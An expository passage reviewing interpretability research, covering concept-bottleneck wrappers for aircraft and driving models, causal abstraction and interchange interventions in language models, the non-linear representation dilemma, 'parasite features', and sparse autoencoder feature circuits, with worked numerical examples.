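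Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete and a model confined to an incomplete one will be inaccurate. He trained bird models with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6 per cent of the birds, and one with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3 per cent. People could still correct the second model, because its training penalised wrong answers given after all its concepts had been corrected. For a typical species, about four of the second model's five most heavily weighted units were also among the top five concepts of the model without leakage.

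This is a good argument for using such a model, since a partial explanation of an accurate prediction may be more useful than a full explanation of a poor one. But the extra 26 points of accuracy come from information outside the 22 concepts, so an explanation that mentions only those concepts can't account for that gain. An auditor looking for a forbidden influence would want to check the 500 unnamed units first.

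### Wrapping a finished model

Building a bottleneck model from scratch is expensive, and a company may already have a model that works. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a bottleneck to an existing model. The wrapper, CW-Net, freezes a driving planner but replaces its last layer with two new ones. The first scores concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the second uses those scores to choose the car's path. Because the decision depends only on the concept scores, Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful. They also tested the explanations on people, including a driver in a real car.

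The claim is true of the scores taken together, but an explanation cites particular concepts. The wrapper's score for "close to cyclist" can vary even when there is no cyclist, and the next layer can use that variation. An explanation that cites the high-scoring concepts may therefore miss what drove the decision.

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, measured how often this happens and built CCW-Net, a wrapper meant to prevent it. CCW-Net represents each concept by a vector, which has 16 numbers in the main aircraft experiment. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, shows whether the concept is present, and its direction can show how it is present, such as how steep a climb is. An absent concept should have a vector close to zero. The final part of the wrapper, the head, combines the vectors into an output using a weighted sum, so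 a zero vector adds nothing to the sum, though it can slightly change the weights of the other vectors.

Training rewards correct outputs and correct concepts, and adds three causal losses. Here h(M) is the head's output from all the concept vectors, h(0) is its output when they are all zero, and eⱼ is the change from h(0) when only concept j's vector is switched on.

- Necessity concerns absent concepts. A second network generates a vector that the concept might have had if it had been present. The loss penalises any change in the output when this vector replaces the real one.
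- Sufficiency requires the present concepts to account for the right answer. Adding their separate effects eⱼ to h(0) should give the expert's output.
- Independence requires the effects to add up. The sum of eⱼ over all concepts should equal h(M) − h(0).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft's pitch command is 0 when all the vectors are zero, 0.2 with only "lead pursuit" switched on, 0.5 with only "climb", and 0.9 with both. The separate effects sum to 0.7, so the independence loss is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. If the expert's command was 0.9, the sufficiency loss is also 0.04. Training would adjust the vectors and the head until the separate effects summed to the combined effect. An optional fourth loss stops one present concept from accounting for the entire effect.

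The necessity loss requires that *adding* an absent concept change nothing, whereas a cause is usually called necessary if removing it would prevent the effect. If a model satisfied this loss perfectly, a user who switched on a concept the model had missed would not change its output unless she also switched off another. Rountree and colleagues do not report any tests of correcting concepts by hand.

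### Aircraft, a racing game and birds

In the aircraft task, a trained policy controls the pitch and roll of a simulated aircraft as it follows another through manoeuvres. The four concepts come from pilots' manuals. The follower's nose points either ahead of the leader (lead pursuit) or behind it (lag pursuit), and the follower either climbs or dives, so two concepts are always present.

To measure effects, Rountree and colleagues compare groups of test cases whose labels differ by one swap, such as lead pursuit in a climb and lead pursuit in a dive. They find similar cases in the two groups and build hybrids, with some concept vectors from a climbing case and others from a diving one. A vector's effect is the average change in the head's output when that vector switches from its climbing to its diving version. The researchers then calculate how much of the summed effects belongs to concepts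 labelled present:

share = effects of present concepts / effects of all concepts

For the aircraft, the score includes a vector only when its label stays the same. In the swap from climb to dive, for example, it includes the vectors for lead and lag pursuit. If the aircraft is in lead pursuit throughout, the lag vector should have no effect.

The racing game has three concepts (straight, left and right), one of which is always present. The comparison is simpler for the birds, where the researchers set each of the 112 concepts to "absent" in turn and record how much the output changes.

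| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the causal losses | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% (CW-Net) |
| Racing game | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% (CW-Net) |
| Birds | not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% (bottleneck model) |

A model can recognise a concept reliably and still base its decision on something else. CW-Net identified the aircraft's lead and lag pursuit correctly in 91 per cent of cases, and its climbing and diving in 98 per cent. Yet the shares of CW-Net's effect that came from present and absent concepts are what one would expect if the effects were spread evenly over all the concepts. The bird bottleneck model predicted concepts with 97.7 per cent accuracy, but more than half of its effect came from concepts labelled absent.

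Most of CCW-Net's advantage comes from its architecture, in which absent concepts have vectors near zero. The causal losses added about 6 points for the aircraft and 2 in the racing game. Neither bird model used these losses, so the advantage on the birds comes from the architecture.

The bird comparison is less impressive than it looks for three reasons. The bottleneck model's training gave concept errors a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for CCW-Net, and small weights encourage leakage. The network under the wrapper had seen about 80 per cent of the test pictures during its own training. Only about 7 of the 112 concepts are present in an average picture, so tiny effects of the other 105 can add up to a large share of the total. Judging from the figures, an average present concept still had roughly ten times the effect of an average absent one in the bottleneck model, and more than a hundred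 times the effect in CCW-Net.

### Removed, merged and mislabelled concepts

Rountree and colleagues also changed the aircraft's vocabulary and labels, using a version of CCW-Net with a larger concept encoder. The last column gives the mean squared error of the model's pitch and roll commands.

| Change | Share of present concepts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 0.123 |
| Concept labels for only 10% of the data | 93.3% | 0.125 |
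| "Dive" removed | 94.6% | 0.124 |
| "Lag pursuit" removed | 79.9% | 0.123 |
| "Climb" and "dive" merged | 97.4% | 0.122 |
| "Lead" and "lag pursuit" merged | 95.6% | 0.121 |
| 10% of labels wrong | 71.6% | 0.121 |
| 20% of labels wrong | 66.1% | 0.121 |
| A placebo concept added | 61.1% | 0.123 |

Missing labels did little harm, but when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, the share fell by almost 26 points. Accuracy in telling lead from lag pursuit fell only from 96.4 to 96.2 per cent. This is probably because a model trained on wrong labels learns never to be certain that a concept is absent. It still gives the right answer, but the absent concept's vector is no longer close to zero and can affect the output. Checking only the accuracy of the concepts would not reveal this problem.

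The placebo, a concept with no bearing on the flying, accounted for 36 per cent of the effect. In a smaller version of the model, it accounted for 28 per cent with the causal losses and 98 per cent without them. The losses therefore made a much bigger difference in the smaller model than in the main experiment, but even with them, an explanation could attribute about a third of the effect to an irrelevant concept.

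Merging "climb" and "dive" left the share at 97 per cent, which Rountree and colleagues count as a sign of robustness, but the result also exposes a weakness in the score. The merged concept is always present, so its presence doesn't show whether the aircraft is climbing or diving, yet the commands were as accurate as before. Any information the head needed about climbing or diving must have reached it inside vectors whose names don't indicate it. The score misses this leakage because it checks only whether an effect passes through a present concept, not whether the effect is related to the concept's name.

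Concept vectors leave a lot of room for leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that an earlier kind of model with concept vectors may be less interpretable than an ordinary bottleneck, since richer representations tend to leak more. When Rountree and colleagues reduced each aircraft concept to a single number, CCW-Net's error rose from 0.123 to 0.412, and the share fell to 70 per cent. Much of what the aircraft does therefore depends on the vectors' directions, which have no names in the explanation.

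### Explaining the wrapper or the original

Rountree and colleagues say that the effects they report hold only within the wrapper. CCW-Net learns a new mapping from the original model's last internal layer to the output. The original model may use that layer quite differently, even if both give nearly the same commands.

The results hint at how loosely the two are connected. In climbs with lead pursuit, "lead pursuit" accounted for an average of 63 per cent of the effect over ten training runs, with a margin of error of 16 points. This implies that single runs typically differed from the average by more than 20 points, even though the underlying flight policy was frozen. An engineer who asked which concept mattered more could therefore get different answers from two equally good wrappers of the same policy.

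The objection no longer applies if the wrapper replaces the original, because the explanation is then about the model that makes the decisions. Replacing the original also makes the wrapper's accuracy more important. In the racing game, the CCW-Net with the 89.8 per cent share used a single number for each concept and had an error of 0.042, against 0.0015 for CW-Net. Both could still complete the track. A version with 16-number vectors reduced the error to 0.0025, but its share was only 75 per cent.

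The independence loss raises a similar problem. Real decisions often depend on combinations of concepts. For example, a pilot might pull up harder in a climb with lead pursuit than the two separate adjustments would suggest. The loss penalises any difference between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects, which pushes the wrapper towards a model without such interactions. The wrapper may then leave out interactions that the original model uses.

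Vectors can also hide an interaction between concepts. The vector for "climb" depends on the aircraft's whole situation, so it can encode "climbing while in lead pursuit" and add the extra pull by itself. The effects then sum correctly, but the explanation attributes to "climb" alone an effect that required both concepts. Leaving out the independence loss lowered the aircraft's share only from 97.3 to 94.8 per cent, an acceptable drop where combinations of concepts matter.

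## Language models matched to simple algorithms

A wrapper changes the model it is supposed to explain. Researchers can instead leave a finished model as it is and write a simple algorithm for one task. The algorithm is readable from the start because a person wrote it. To test whether the model carries out the algorithm, researchers intervene on both and check whether the results agree.

### A network that compares pairs

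Psychologists study abstract thinking in children and animals with a task in which the participant sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. A pair of circles and a pair of stars do, because the objects match in each pair. A circle with a star and a square with a moon also do, because the objects differ in each pair. A pair of circles and a star with a moon don't. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and answers "true" if the two results are the same.

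Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small hand-built network to show what it means for a network to carry out this algorithm. Its inputs are four numbers, x₁ to x₄, which stand for the objects. It works as follows:

- Two neurons compare the first pair. One holds x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, or 0 where that is negative. Their sum is the distance between the two numbers, d₁.
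- Two more neurons do the same for the second pair, and their sum is d₂.
- The four neurons of the next layer hold d₁ − d₂, d₂ − d₁ (again with 0 in place of negative numbers), d₁ and d₂.
- The output neuron adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others.

The whole calculation amounts to

output = |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99 × (d₁ + d₂), or 0 if that is negative

An output of 0 means "true", and a positive output means "false". For the input (3, 3, 5, 2), d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 3, so the output is 3 − 2.97 = 0.03. The network correctly gives "false".

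Correct answers alone don't show that the network follows the algorithm, since many different calculations could produce them. The hypothesis is that the first two neurons together stand for "the first pair matches", and the next two stand for "the second pair matches". Each variable is true when its two neurons are equal. An interchange intervention tests this hypothesis. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with the values they take on another input, the source. She then makes the corresponding replacement in the algorithm and compares the outputs. The table shows this procedure worked out by hand.

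| Run | First pair's neurons | Second pair's neurons | Output | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3, 3, 5, 2) | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0.03: false | false |
| Source (1, 4, 6, 6) | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 0.03: false | false |
| Base with the source's second pair | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0: true | true |
| Base with the source's first pair | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 0: true | true |

Both original inputs give "false", but each mixture gives "true", as the algorithm predicts, because both pairs count as matching in the third row and as different in the fourth.

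The result depends on which neurons the experimenter chooses. Suppose the experimenter had guessed that a single neuron, the one holding x₃ − x₄, stands for "the second pair matches". On the source (1, 1, 2, 6), this neuron is 0 because 2 − 6 is negative. Copying only that 0 into the run on (3, 3, 5, 2) leaves both of the second pair's neurons at 0, so the network outputs "true". But the second pair differs in both inputs, so the algorithm still predicts "false", and this one mismatch is enough to reject the guess.

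### Causal abstraction

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two always give matching results. Geiger and colleagues write the condition with two translations. One, τ, turns the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm:

τ(network run with i) = algorithm run with ω(i)

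Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. This is a precise version of the requirement that total cholesterol failed. Many different activations count as "the second pair differs", and the output must not depend on which of them the network has. For example, if the first pair matches, the output is "false" whether the second pair differs by 1 or by 3.

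This network matches the algorithm exactly on inputs of 0 and 1, the only ones the algorithm's formal version uses, but the match can fail on larger numbers. On the input (1000, 0, 1, 0), both pairs differ, so the answer should be "true", but the output is 999 − 990.99 = 8.01, which means "false". The formula implies that, on every input, the network outputs "true" exactly when the larger distance is at most 199 times the smaller one. This rule is more accurate than the algorithm and doesn't need the concept of sameness, but it would leave most readers unsure what the network is for.

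Geiger and colleagues discuss this kind of choice in general terms. If a network departs from a simple algorithm on a few inputs, we can say that it runs the simple algorithm with errors or that it runs a more complicated one perfectly. The first description lets us explain a wrong answer by saying that some neurons *misrepresent* a pair as matching. Under the second, the network makes no mistakes. Many philosophers think that an internal state can't represent anything unless it can also misrepresent it, so we may be able to say what a network's activations mean only if we prefer the simpler, slightly less accurate description.

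### Alignment maps and a price comparison

Networks that learn from examples rarely represent each variable in its own set of neurons. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same task, they found no set of neurons that stood for either variable. They found the variables after rotating a layer's activations, which mixes the neurons reversibly, like the inserted matrices in the pedestrian study.

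An alignment map matches each variable of the algorithm to the part of a network's activations that represents it. In this line of work, the map consists of a reversible function φ, which rewrites a layer's activation vector in new coordinates, and an assignment of some of those coordinates to each variable. To perform an interchange intervention, the experimenter applies φ to the activations from the base and the source, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and applies the inverse of φ to get a vector that the rest of the network can use.

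Researchers usually find φ by training it, with the network's weights fixed, so that the network's outputs after interchange interventions match the algorithm's as often as possible. They then test φ on new pairs of inputs. The interchange accuracy is the share of interventions after which the two outputs match.

In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford University applied this method to Alpaca, a now outdated language model with seven billion weights. The prompt asked Alpaca to say "yes" only if an item's price lay between two amounts, such as 2.50 and 7.50 dollars. The proposed algorithm had two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the price was above the lower limit and one for whether it was below the upper limit. Alpaca answered about 85 per cent of the questions correctly. The best interchange accuracy was about 86 per cent for the two-variable algorithm and about 90 per cent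 for an algorithm that singled out only the lower limit.

The researchers also tried two other algorithms that would give the same answers. One calculated how far the price was from the middle of the range, and the other stored the range as a single item and compared the price with it in one step. These reached only about 70 and 72 per cent. Interventions could therefore distinguish between explanations that ordinary questions could not. The two-variable explanation is also easy to understand, because a reader can use it to work out what Alpaca should do with a price of 8 dollars, and what it should do if someone flips the result of its upper-limit check.

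This result depends on φ being a rotation. Had the researchers allowed any reversible function, all four algorithms might have fitted.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers interventions whose values come from actual inputs, as in the experiments above, and it makes five assumptions:

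- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
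- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers, the usual type of language model, when their weights are still random. The last assumption is needed because a network that fails at the task would give different outputs from a correct algorithm even without an intervention.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a layer with two neurons. By the second assumption, each input has its own activation vector, so φ can rewrite the vector for input 17 as (17, 17) and the one for input 42 as (42, 42). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, which determines whether the input's second pair matches, so the first coordinate can stand for "the second pair matches".

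Suppose an experimenter takes this variable's value from input 42 and puts it into the run on input 17. The new coordinates are (42, 17). No actual input has these coordinates, so we can still choose which activation vector φ matches with them. The pair determines the algorithm's answer, because it specifies the variable's value on input 42 and everything else from input 17. If that answer is "true", we choose an activation vector that no input produces and that makes the remaining layers output "true". The third assumption guarantees at least one vector that gives this output, and small changes to it don't alter the output, so there is a whole region of them. The region contains uncountably many vectors and there are only countably many mixtures of inputs, so there are always enough. Repeating the construction layer by layer completes the proof.

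The resulting map is a huge lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to turn a suitable vector into "true" or "false", and all the reasoning about pairs takes place in the map. An experimenter who intervenes using the map can still control the network exactly as the algorithm specifies.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object runs almost any program, because one can always find some mapping from the object's states to the program's. David Chalmers and others replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations to one another. Geiger and colleagues describe the 2025 theorem as an even stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because the same conclusion follows even when the causal requirement is met.

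### Perfect scores on random models

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, up to reversible neural networks. On the task with the two pairs, they studied a trained three-layer network. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for the two-variable algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A researcher who used only linear maps could have concluded that the network works out the two comparisons early and combines them later. With the most complex maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, which removed the evidence for that conclusion. These maps also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights.

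The exception was an algorithm that stored a copy of the first object and then calculated the answer in a single step. Its interchange accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every type of map. Further tests suggested that the network's activations did contain the first object, but that the map was too small to use it. Some algorithms can therefore still fail when the map is limited, but the failure may be due to the map as much as the network.

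The second task gave Pythia language models short texts that broke off just before a name. In one, Juana and Kristi find a mango in a bar and Kristi then gives it away, so the missing name is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Only the two largest of the four models, with 160 and 410 million weights, had learned the task. The complex maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with all four sizes, and they reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on models whose weights were still random.

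A model with random weights produces gibberish, so it can't be carrying out this algorithm in any ordinary sense. The map must have learned the task during its own training and then made the model output the answers. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so these results go beyond it. They are also more worrying in practice, because they show that a map can get a perfect score even when the model can't do the task.

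Linear maps gave more sensible results. As the largest of these models trained, the linear maps' interchange accuracy rose along with the model's own performance and approached 100 per cent only at the end, while the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout. This seems to favour allowing only linear maps, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. Even their linear maps sometimes had higher interchange accuracy than the model had on the task, which suggests that these maps can also learn some of the task. The same may be true of the map used for Alpaca, which had an interchange accuracy of 90 per cent when the model's task accuracy was 85 per cent.

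Banning complex maps could also hide real structure. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol in the direction of its contribution to the activations, and the symbol's position in the size of that contribution. No linear map can separate variables stored this way. Researchers therefore face what the paper calls a dilemma, because they may reject a true explanation if they use only linear maps, but can't reject a false one if they allow powerful maps.

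### Gender that controls a verb

A year later, some of the same researchers found that linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from an algorithm that no competent model of English would use, in which the verb is singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman. It would continue "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are".

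Suppose we give an ordinary language model an extra neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. No later neuron receives its output, so it has no effect on what the model writes. The model also has a direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can link the extra neuron to this direction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra neuron is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and that the model writes "is" when its number direction is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so the number direction is −1 for each. Rotating these two quantities by 45 degrees gives, apart from a scaling factor, their sum and their difference:

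| | Gender | Number | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | is |
| Woman | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | is |
| Man, with the woman's sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | are |
| Woman, with the man's sum | 0 | −4 | −4 | 4 | is |

Replacing only the man's sum changes the verb to "are" because the map carries the difference in gender into the number direction. This makes his gender appear to control the verb. The paper calls such a match a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, and the two can be unrelated in the model itself.

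For any linear map, one can write an interchange of a single coordinate as

new = base + [r · (source − base)] × w

Here r is the direction along which the map measures the difference between the two inputs, and w is the direction in which it moves the base. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, so it must use a compromise between them, such as the diagonal above. This works only if the signal that separates the inputs is strong. In the table, a gender signal of ±1 would have moved the man's value along the number direction only to 0. Other linear maps can measure along one direction and move the base as far as necessary along another. *Parasite Features* proves that a perfect match exists for such maps if the two groups of inputs are clearly separated, some direction controls the output, and the inputs within each group are similar enough. It also proves that a rotation is enough under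 stricter conditions.

### Verbs, sums and restaurant meals

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real language models, without adding any neurons. Each map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates, so it was barely more flexible than the rotations others use.

For the verbs, the researchers trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences with singular subjects and tested them on 50 new pairs. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the model towards the verb form that the absurd algorithm predicts. In Alibaba's Qwen2, the best layer's figures imply that the swap multiplied the odds of the predicted verb form by about 17 with the more flexible map, compared with about 8 with a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did as well as the more flexible map, multiplying the odds by about 12. Restricting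 maps to rotations therefore doesn't reliably prevent a model from matching an absurd algorithm.

This match would not mislead anyone for long, because without an intervention the models write "is" after "the woman", which contradicts the algorithm. The second experiment is more troubling because researchers had seriously proposed its algorithm. It adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school, with a variable for carrying the one. For example, adding 27 and 64 to get 91 involves a carry, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If the "no carry" value from the second sum replaces the carry in the first, the answer should become 81.

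Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with eight billion weights, gets more than 99 per cent of these sums right. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it. With the slightly more flexible map, the interventions worked well, which looks at first like a discovery that the model carries the one. Three further checks point the other way:

- The researchers trained new maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, instead of by 10. Every version worked at least 96.6 per cent of the time, although no method of addition uses a carry to change a sum by 7.
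- They removed the two coordinates from the activations altogether. Accuracy was 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent for the intact model and about the same after removing two random coordinates. The model evidently has little need of them, though other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one.
- They moved sums to many different points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. All the original sums lay in a region where the answer stayed the same.

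For comparison, the researchers ran the third check on a variable that English does use, whether the subject is singular or plural. The sentences lay in the regions that produced their own verb forms, and the two directions were not at right angles.

This particular match is therefore no evidence that Llama 3.1 has a carry variable, though the model might store one in a way that no linear map can find. Checking whether an intervention produces unnatural activations would not necessarily help. The direction that changes the output may be one the model uses all the time, so the altered activations can resemble ones it reaches on other inputs.

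### Explanations that have to predict

Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem but still defend the method. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if at least one reversible map makes the interventions match, however strange the map, because the map gives real control over the network. But they deny that every such implementation is an explanation. People almost always want to know what a system will do with new inputs, after further training, or on a task that nobody has defined completely, so a good explanation has to help them predict more than its behaviour on a fixed list of inputs.

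Their example is a child who solves the task of the two pairs with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If she solves it by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, the original explanation was wrong or too broad. For a network to pass such a test, new inputs must produce the right values in the part of its activations that represents "the second pair matches". There is no reason to expect this if the map doesn't reflect how the network works.

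There is some evidence that the test is useful. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others, who used only linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables in language models. They could then better predict whether the models would succeed on unusual versions of a task, such as the price comparison with amounts in Turkish lira. The test also exposes some false matches. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, interchange accuracy was low, as it would be if the map were a lookup table covering only the names it was trained on.

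Testing a map on new inputs answers the theorem reasonably well, since the proof doesn't cover inputs outside the list used to construct the map. It answers the experiments less well, because many of the complex maps, including those for random models, worked on new combinations of familiar names. A researcher therefore has to choose new inputs that are different enough, and there is no rule for how different they must be.

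The parasite features are a harder case because they do generalise. In another experiment, *Parasite Features* trained a map to make Llama 3.1's judgement of a review's sentiment depend on whether the review was about food or entertainment, then tested it on nouns and adjectives not used in training. Swapping "concert" for "breakfast" inside the model changed its judgement of "impressive and rewarding" in the intended direction, and on average the swaps multiplied the odds of the desired answer by 37. The map had captured a real difference between food and entertainment and a real way to control the model's sentiment judgement. Both carry over to new words, although the model doesn't use the first to determine the second.

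Every swap passes through the map, so predicting the results of further swaps is not enough. Predictions about what the model does when the map is not involved are more revealing. The gender algorithm predicts "are" after "the woman", but the models output "is". The carry algorithm predicts that addition will get worse without the carry, but it barely did. Predictions about a model's errors could also help. If Llama 3.1 carries the one, its rare wrong sums should sometimes be off by exactly 10, and changing the carry variable should correct those errors.

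Geiger and colleagues do not offer a general rule for which maps to allow, and they expect the right restrictions to vary between systems and tasks. On their view, meeting the definition of causal abstraction is not enough, and each explanation needs its own supporting evidence. That seems right, but it means that an interchange accuracy of 95 per cent is weak evidence on its own.

### Faithful but no easier to read

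Even a perfect match with an acceptable map would not guarantee an explanation that people can use. A circuit is the part of a network's computation that produces its output on some task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as a causal model that abstracts the circuit and gives nearly the same outputs. By this definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself, because every intervention matches when the alignment map sends each neuron to itself. Sun and Toneva remark that this is "not very useful".

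At the opposite extreme, a single variable for the whole network is just as accurate, but it explains as little as the catch-all variable did for the pigeon. A faithful explanation can lie at either extreme or anywhere in between. The algorithm for the two pairs is understandable because someone chose variables that people already use, such as whether two things are the same. Researchers can use causal abstraction to test whether those variables fit the network, but not to choose them.

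Sun and Toneva's method estimates whether two networks use the same algorithm, without requiring a readable description of that algorithm. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then checks whether the activations of the two networks are as similar as the activations of variants of the same network. The score is 1 if the two networks can't be distinguished this way.

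The first test used 600 networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six known algorithms, four that sorted the list and two that counted duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, they compared Pythia models with GPT-2 models, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If a small Pythia model and a large one use the same algorithm, researchers need to study only the small one, though they still have to describe the algorithm in words.

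A person can quickly write down several plausible algorithms for comparing two pairs of objects, checking whether a price falls within a range, or adding two numbers. But a language model's main task is to predict the next piece of any text, and nobody knows how to write a readable algorithm for that. Sun and Toneva found that GPT-2's method for predicting closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation resembles its method for identifying parts of speech. For most of what a language model does, though, researchers still have no algorithm to test, so they need another source of variables.

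## Language models broken into many learned features

A second network can also learn the variables, as in Harradon and colleagues' pedestrian study. Researchers now do this on a much larger scale with language models, extracting thousands or millions of features from a model's activations. They then work out what each feature means and measure how the features affect one another and the output. They don't have to guess in advance what the model might be computing, but a list of thirty million features is not obviously easier to understand than the model itself.

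### Sparse autoencoders

A language model's neurons make poor variables because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts again. It takes the activation vector x from one place in the model and rewrites it with a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

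f = σ(Wx + c)

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

The first line computes the features' activations, and σ sets most of them to zero. In the second line, each active feature adds its own direction v, multiplied by its activation. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the error, the part of x that the features fail to reproduce. In the basic version, training adjusts everything except x to minimise

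loss = |ε|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The second term penalises activity, and λ sets how heavily.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder has three features: "legal language" with the direction (1, 0), "French" with (0, 1) and "cooking" with (0.6, 0.8). A recipe produces the activations (3.1, 4). "Legal language" at 3.1 and "French" at 4 would reproduce them exactly, but with λ = 0.1 the loss would be 0 + 0.71 = 0.71. "Cooking" alone at 5 gives (3, 4), which is slightly off, but the loss is 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. Training therefore favours the description with one active feature. To switch "cooking" off, an experimenter subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and lets the model continue from (0.1, 0), which is the reconstruction error.

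The penalty also partly answers the inverse-matrix argument. A reversible mixture of the features would carry the same information, but it would usually need more variables to be active at once. This is a reason to prefer one set of variables over another, though it doesn't guarantee that people will understand the preferred set.

### How features get their names

A new feature has a number but no label. In the standard automated method, a program collects the texts on which the feature is most active, and a language model labels the feature by describing what they have in common. Another language model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new texts, and the label is scored on the accuracy of those predictions. People can also read the texts and write labels themselves. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic,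 generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

People also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues studied how a model adds two-digit numbers, where they could check each feature on all 10,000 possible sums. From example texts alone, they had concluded that one feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it actually meant "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". Both labels fit the examples, but only the first predicts that the feature will be active for 17 + 28. They remark that their labels must be much worse for something as vague as refusing a request, where no such check exists.

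Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object to the whole procedure because the texts show when a feature is active but not what it changes. They look instead at which words a feature makes more likely, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" for one feature. They count a feature as semantic if its top ten words are similar in spelling and, to the model, in meaning, and if its effect is concentrated on few words. About a quarter of the features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models passed. The exact share means little because the researchers chose the thresholds, but the test picks out features with real effects. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, switching off a feature that passed affected its top word more than switching off a comparable feature that failed. Features that fail may still do something useful, such as directing the model's attention to a particular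 word, which a label like "texts about cold" would not show.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used features to find out what a classifier relied on and then to change it. They trained sparse autoencoders throughout Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 64 features for every number in an activation vector. To measure how much a feature matters, they used an interchange intervention:

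effect = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

Here a is the feature's activation on the text x, a′ is its activation on a contrasting text, and m measures the output. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", m is the model's preference for "are" over "is". Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, the rates at which m changes with each activation. The features and error terms with large effects make up the circuit.

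When the model chose between singular and plural verbs, circuits of fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of its performance. It took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates the advantage of features, because each error term counts as one item even though it is a whole vector of unexplained activity. Removing the error terms from the model's main stream of activations severely damaged its performance.

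The researchers then trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could match the labels using either gender or profession. The circuit behind its decisions contained 67 features. The researchers read examples for each one and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as features that promoted words associated with women. In one version of the method, they then trained the classifier further on the same biased data.

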